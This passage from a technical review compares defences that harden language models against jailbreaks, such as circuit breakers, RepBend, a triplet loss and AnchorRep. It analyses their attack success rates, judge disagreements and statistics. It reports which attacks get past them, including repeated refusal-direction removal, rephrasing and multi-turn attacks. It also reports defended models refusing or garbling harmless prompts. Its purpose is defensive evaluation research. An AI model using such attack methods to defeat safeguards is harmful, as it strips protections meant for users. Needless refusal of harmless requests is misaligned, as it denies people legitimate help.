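The triplet defence pushes benign and harmful representations apart, while INSEP makes them overlap along the line between their averages. They differ because they address different threats. The triplet defence is designed for jailbreak prompts, where separation should help the model break down on harmful text while still working normally on benign text. INSEP is designed for attackers who can edit the weights, since separation could give them a clear direction to remove.

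The severity of that conflict depends on whether removing the direction also undoes the defence. Removing a single direction does not seem to undo circuit breakers. Brugere and colleagues cite work in which this defence withstood the removal of one direction but failed when the attacker removed several.

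## Language models: what the experiments show

In experiments by Simko and colleagues, their triplet defence usually did better than circuit breakers and RepBend. Part of its lead is too large to be chance. But the experiments can't show that the lead comes from comparing distances, because the defences differ in several other ways and another group ranked them differently in later tests.

### The main comparison

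The study covers two models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For circuit breakers and RepBend, Simko and colleagues used the defended models released by those methods' developers. The harmful requests came from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark. On Llama, they ran two token-level attacks, which change the text of the prompt, and an embedding-level attack, which changes the vectors that encode it. They ran the embedding-level attack in six settings on each of 41 requests and counted only the most harmful of the six answers for each request.

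Two judge models rated the answers. HarmBench's classifier outputs yes or no. The StrongREJECT classifier outputs a score from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.5 counted as a success for the attacker. The table gives attack success rates on Llama for the stronger of the two token-level attacks.

| Defence | Token-level, HarmBench | Token-level, StrongREJECT | Embedding-level, HarmBench | Embedding-level, StrongREJECT |
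|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.50% | 40.00% | 100.00% | 90.24% |
| Circuit breakers | 13.75% | 3.75% | 90.24% | 29.27% |
| RepBend | 11.25% | 6.25% | 73.17% | 39.02% |
| Triplet | 0.00% | 0.00% | 65.85% | 12.20% |
| Triplet with adversarial hard negatives | 3.75% | 2.50% | 75.61% | 4.88% |

Simko and colleagues summarise these results as a drop from 29% to 5% under embedding-level attack and from 14% to 0% under token-level attack. Both figures are correct, but neither version achieves both drops under one judge. The first drop was measured with the StrongREJECT judge on the version with adversarial hard negatives, and the second with the HarmBench judge on the version without them.

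The token-level results cover 80 requests. By the HarmBench judge, the stronger attack succeeded 11 times against circuit breakers and never against the plain triplet defence. A gap this large would be very unlikely if the two defences were equally good (p < 0.001). By the StrongREJECT judge, the counts are 3 and 0, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.25). The weaker attack hardly ever succeeded against any of the defences, so its results can't be used to rank them.

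### Why the judges disagree

Under embedding-level attack, the HarmBench judge classified 37 of the 41 answers from circuit breakers as harmful, and StrongREJECT classified 12 as harmful. Simko and colleagues explain that HarmBench's classifier tends to rely on the first words of an answer. A model with one of these defences may begin to comply and then produce gibberish, and the HarmBench judge often counts such an answer as a successful attack even though the attacker has learned nothing.

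StrongREJECT's score is therefore closer to what these defences try to achieve, but it isn't a settled standard. The classifier has only two billion parameters, and Simko and colleagues support their explanation with an example instead of human ratings of the answers. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends checking judges against independently assigned labels, for several attacks and response styles. It also warns that a judge can match the reference success rate and still be wrong about individual answers.

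Which triplet version looks better depends on the judge. Adding adversarial hard negatives lowered the attack success rate from 12% to 5% when judged by StrongREJECT, but raised it from 66% to 76% when judged by HarmBench.

### How much depends on the attack settings

Yousefpour and colleagues, who developed RepBend, reported a 3.33% success rate for an embedding-level attack on their defended Llama model. Simko and colleagues later measured 73.17% with the same HarmBench classifier. Much of the gap probably arises because they tried six settings and counted the worst result for each prompt. Individually, the settings gave rates between 2% and 37% against RepBend, so a single setting could have roughly reproduced the original figure.

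The ranking of the defences also depends on the settings. By StrongREJECT, one setting succeeded 20% of the time against RepBend and 2% against circuit breakers, while another succeeded 2% of the time against RepBend and 12% against circuit breakers. The next table shows the average and the worst single setting for each defence. It includes two reduced versions of the triplet loss from Simko and colleagues' ablation.

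| Defence | Average over six settings | Worst setting |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 6.91% | 12.20% |
| RepBend | 8.54% | 19.51% |
| Triplet, circuit-breaker-like version | 4.88% | 9.76% |
| Triplet without the benign negative | 1.22% | 2.44% |
| Full triplet | 2.44% | 9.76% |
| Full triplet with adversarial hard negatives | 0.49% | 2.44% |

These figures are from the paper's appendix. The main text appears to swap the columns for StrongREJECT's success rate and its average score. With 41 requests, the success rate in any one setting must be a multiple of 1/41 (about 2.44%), and only the appendix's labels fit this constraint. The main text also gives the triplet defence a worst case of 2%, which is true of the version with adversarial hard negatives but not the plain version.

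### Which differences hold

With 41 requests, each success adds 2.4 percentage points to the success rate. The table shows counts calculated from the StrongREJECT percentages for the embedding-level attack, with 95% Wilson confidence intervals.

| Defence | Successes out of 41 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 12 | 29.27% | 18–44% |
| RepBend | 16 | 39.02% | 26–54% |
| Triplet, circuit-breaker-like version | 9 | 21.95% | 12–37% |
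| Triplet without the benign negative | 3 | 7.32% | 3–19% |
| Full triplet | 5 | 12.20% | 5–26% |
| Full triplet with adversarial hard negatives | 2 | 4.88% | 1–16% |

The full triplet probably does outperform RepBend (p = 0.01 by Fisher's exact test), and the version with adversarial hard negatives probably outperforms circuit breakers (p = 0.007). The plain triplet's lead over circuit breakers could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

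None of the differences within the triplet family is statistically significant. The count falls from 9 with the circuit-breaker-like version to 5 with the full triplet (p = 0.38). The drop from 9 to 3 is not significant either (p = 0.12), nor is the drop from 5 to 2 with adversarial hard negatives (p = 0.43).

These tests treat the results for each defence as independent, although every defence faced the same 41 requests. A test that paired results by request would be more appropriate, but it requires the result for each request. The intervals also don't account for variation between training runs. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* advises treating differences as descriptive unless researchers report how much results vary between complete runs, and Simko and colleagues give results for one model per version.

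### Taking the ablation apart

The study's closest comparison of absolute and relative losses is between the circuit-breaker-like version and the full triplet. The circuit-breaker-like version holds benign representations near their old positions and pushes harmful ones away up to a fixed threshold, so both of its representation terms are absolute. It uses the same mixed distance and KL term as the full triplet. There were 9 successes with the circuit-breaker-like version and 5 with the full triplet, which doesn't establish a difference between the two kinds of loss.

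Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because no experiment in the study changes only the coupling between the loss terms. The version without the benign negative adds a pull towards the mean of the harmful representations and also puts the pull and the push under one hinge. The full triplet then adds the distance from benign text to that mean and makes the benign loss relative too. If the drop from 9 to 3 is real, the pull alone could have caused it.

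The attack results don't support Simko and colleagues' conclusion that the ablation shows the importance of the benign negative. The embedding-level attack succeeded 3 times against the version without the benign negative and 5 times against the full triplet. The weaker token-level attack succeeded on 1.43% of requests without it and none with it, a difference of one request.

The comparisons with the released models involve even more changes. Moving from circuit breakers to the circuit-breaker-like version changes the training data, replaces separate length and angle measures with the mixed distance, adds the KL term, and lengthens training. The count falls only from 12 to 9, and Simko and colleagues say this similar performance confirms that the two losses correspond. But the intervals, 18–44% and 12–37%, are wide enough that quite different defences could also look similar.

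The largest drop in successful attacks is from 16 against RepBend to 3 against the triplet version without the benign negative (p = 0.001). Both methods use training data from the same three sources. Simko and colleagues attribute the drop to the margin, but the distance measure, the length of training and the make-up of the cluster also changed. The drop is good evidence that the new method as a whole resists this attack better than the released RepBend model, but much weaker evidence that any one change is responsible.

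### Mistral

The results on Mistral are less favourable to the triplet defence. Under embedding-level attack, the StrongREJECT judge gives a success rate of 34.15% (14 successes) against the triplet defence and 41.46% (17) against circuit breakers. The HarmBench judge gives 97.56% (40) against the triplet defence and 85.37% (35) against circuit breakers. Neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.65 for StrongREJECT and p = 0.11 for HarmBench).

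Simko and colleagues say their defence still outperforms circuit breakers on Mistral, but this is true only of the StrongREJECT figures. They reused the settings from Llama, so tuning them for Mistral might improve the results. They don't report an embedding-level attack on RepBend for Mistral.

### What the defences cost

A model that answered every prompt with gibberish would get a perfect safety score on StrongREJECT, so attack success rates should be read alongside capability scores. The table gives Llama's scores on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and the part of TruthfulQA where the model writes its own answers.

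| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA, written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.36% | 63.72% | 46.39% |
| Circuit breakers | 75.44% | 63.57% | 48.23% |
| RepBend | 49.05% | 60.26% | 2.08% |
| Triplet without the benign negative | 73.84% | 63.84% | 45.29% |
| Full triplet | 74.30% | 63.85% | 45.65% |
| Full triplet with adversarial hard negatives | 74.91% | 63.38% | 44.55% |

RepBend's score on GSM8K falls from 75% to 49%. In Simko and colleagues' examples, the model starts a calculation sensibly and then produces repeated fragments of words. They suggest that it has overfitted to the defence objective. The triplet versions do not have this problem, even the one without the benign negative, so their scores do not depend on separating benign text from the harmful cluster.

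Yousefpour and colleagues had found that the score on the same benchmark barely fell, from 74.5% to 73.0%. The two groups used different evaluation code, and the released model may not be identical to the one in the original paper. Yousefpour's group also found that only 3 of 320 answers to harmful requests were garbled on Llama. Simko and colleagues found that Mistral kept its mathematics score under RepBend, so the collapse isn't a general property of the loss function.

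Circuit breakers can make a model refuse harmless prompts, which these benchmarks do not measure. Yousefpour and colleagues tested harmless prompts worded to resemble jailbreaks. The original Llama model complied with 92.0% of them, the released circuit-breaker model with 52.4% and RepBend with 89.2%. When Yousefpour and colleagues trained their own circuit-breaker model, it also complied with 89.2%, so differences between training runs can be as large as differences between methods.

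### Measuring generalisation by distance

Simko and colleagues also wanted to know whether a defence still works when harmful text appears in an unfamiliar form. They took 159 harmful requests with answers, and made variants by random capitalisation and by translation into French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Ukrainian. For each variant they compared how far the defence had moved its representation with how far it had moved the original's:

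$$\text{MMDR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{a}\;\frac{d(u'_a,u_a)}{d(u'_i,u_i)}$$

Here i indexes the requests and a indexes the variants of each request. The minimum is the value for the variant that the defence moved least. Simko and colleagues average the result over all layers. If a defence moves an original by 10 and its least affected variant by 8, the ratio is 0.8.

With Euclidean distance, circuit breakers scored 0.63, the circuit-breaker-like version and RepBend each scored 0.70, the version without the benign negative scored 0.78, and both full triplet versions scored 0.80. With cosine distance, scores ranged from 0.49 for circuit breakers to 0.70 for the triplet with adversarial hard negatives.

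The ratio measures how evenly a defence moves harmful text, which is not quite the same as how well it protects the model. A defence that moved every original and every variant by only 0.1 would score a perfect 1, and so would one that scrambled all text, including benign text. The ratio also doesn't depend on whether the model's answers are harmful. RepBend and the circuit-breaker-like version tie by Euclidean distance, but the embedding-level attack succeeded 16 times against one and 9 times against the other.

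The relative terms look less important in the results for single types of variant. With random capitalisation, the circuit-breaker-like version scored 0.93 by Euclidean distance, the full triplet 0.92 and the released circuit breakers 0.76. The circuit-breaker-like version has no relative terms, so something else in the triplet recipe must account for most of the improvement over the released circuit breakers on this type of variant.

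### Tests by other groups

In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) make the broadest independent comparison. They tested the released Llama models for all four defences (circuit breakers, RepBend and both triplet versions) and averaged the verdicts of three judges, including HarmBench's and StrongREJECT's.

An optimised token-level attack succeeded less than 1% of the time against the plain triplet defence and RepBend, and about 4% of the time against circuit breakers. Attacks that rephrase the request in ordinary language succeeded far more often, between about 30% and 45% of the time against all four defences and 55% of the time against the undefended model. Circuit breakers resisted these attacks slightly better than the other defences did.

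The triplet with adversarial hard negatives, the best version in the original embedding-level test, did worst here. The judges' average was about 20% under several attacks and about 25% for harmful requests with no attack, where the undefended model had about 4%. It would be strange if the defence had made Llama more willing to help, and the judges may again be the explanation. If one judge flagged three quarters of the answers because they began compliantly and then broke down, and the other two flagged none, the average would be 25%. Muhamed and colleagues don't discuss this, but separate results for each judge would show whether this happened.

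The ranking changes again under abliteration, the attack that INSEP addresses. When the attacker removed a single refusal direction, models defended with circuit breakers gave harmful answers about 1% of the time, compared with 5% for RepBend, 8% for the triplet with adversarial hard negatives, 18% for the plain triplet and 85% for no defence. When the attacker re-estimated the direction repeatedly, the rate rose to 58% for RepBend and 75% for circuit breakers.

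Muhamed and colleagues also found that RepBend's MMLU score was 3.7 points below the undefended model's, close to the 3.5-point gap in Simko and colleagues' results. The released RepBend model therefore seems to have lost some ability. The plain triplet defence lost only 0.4 points.

None of these tests covers long conversations. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) cites earlier work in which attacks spread over several turns remained highly effective against circuit breakers.

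### AnchorRep: comparing whole sets of prompts

In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) address attacks developed on one model and used on another. They suspect that such attacks transfer because different models arrange harmful prompts in similar ways. Their defence therefore trains a model to arrange these prompts differently from a second, frozen model, the anchor.

To compare the arrangements they use centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, a matrix K holds the dot products between the representations of every two prompts in a set, after subtracting the average representation. Then

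$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_1K_2)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(K_1K_1)\,\mathrm{tr}(K_2K_2)}}$$

which is 1 when the two models arrange the prompts in the same way. Suppose each representation is a single number and the anchor places three prompts at 1, 1 and −2. If the defended model places them at 10, 10 and −20, CKA is still 1. If it places them at 1, −2 and 1, so that the first prompt now sits with the third, CKA falls to 0.25.

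Like the relational losses for image classifiers, this loss term is relative, but it pushes the two sets of similarities apart instead of matching them. It is also scale-free, and rotating all the representations together doesn't change it. A network therefore can't lower it by rotating every harmful representation in the same way, as it could with the circuit-breaker loss.

The other terms in AnchorRep are absolute. They pull the representations of harmful prompts towards a fixed refusal direction, keep representations near their original positions (weighted five times as heavily for benign text), and keep the outputs on benign text close to the original model's. An optional term trains the model on written refusals. Training needs only 30 harmful prompts and no attacks.

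The evidence for the premise is mixed. Among models of the same family, higher CKA was associated with more successful transfer (rank correlation 0.91). Across families the correlation was negative (−0.34), yet the best defences used anchors from a different family.

Wertheizer and colleagues tested AnchorRep on five models with 2,000 attack prompts developed on 20 source models. On Mistral, the attack success rate fell from about 37% to 1.1%. On the other four models, it was about 6% or less without any defence and at most 1.1% with AnchorRep, so most of the evidence comes from Mistral.

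They also retrained the older defences and measured how often each gave garbled answers to 1,320 harmless prompts that look harmful. The table lists these rates beside the success rates for transferred attacks.

| Defence | Llama 3, attacks | Llama 3, garbled | Mistral, attacks | Mistral, garbled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 0.0% | 77.1% | 1.0% | 22.1% |
| RepBend | 1.0% | 0.1% | 1.9% | 10.0% |
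| Triplet | 0.1% | 28.4% | 1.8% | 33.6% |
| AnchorRep | 1.1% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

All four defences stop nearly all the transferred attacks, so AnchorRep's advantage is that it does less damage. Circuit breakers lost only 0.18 points on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, despite garbling 77% of these answers on Llama. The garbling must be concentrated on prompts that resemble harmful ones, which ordinary capability tests don't cover.

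These results do not fairly test the published triplet defence. Wertheizer and colleagues list margins of 2 and 3, whereas Simko and colleagues list 500 and 1,500. Wertheizer and colleagues also used a learning rate ten times as high on Llama. Their triplet model for Mistral lost 32 points on MMLU, while the one Simko and colleagues trained lost almost nothing. This difference suggests that the triplet loss needs careful tuning, even though it has a built-in stopping point.

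In adaptive tests, where the attacker works directly on the defended model, AnchorRep lowered the success rate in 21 of 25 attack-model combinations and raised it in none. But embedding-level attacks still succeeded between 40% and 88% of the time on the two largest models, and the success rate of one rephrasing attack on Llama fell only from 50% to 42%.

The Mistral ablation by Wertheizer and colleagues, which varies only the weight of the CKA term, doesn't support their claim that this term is the core security mechanism.

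| Weight of the CKA term | Success of transferred attacks | Change in refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | +32.4 points |
| 0.18 | 0.0% | +76.4 points |
| 0.7 (chosen) | 1.1% | +4.1 points |
| 1.4 | 0.5% | +49.0 points |

With the relative (CKA) term switched off, the absolute terms alone stopped every transferred attack, but the model refused far too often. Adding the CKA term at the chosen weight reduced those refusals, so its benefit in this ablation is to usability. That benefit appears at only one of the three non-zero weights. Refusals rose, fell and rose again across the weights, which suggests that the balance between the terms is delicate.
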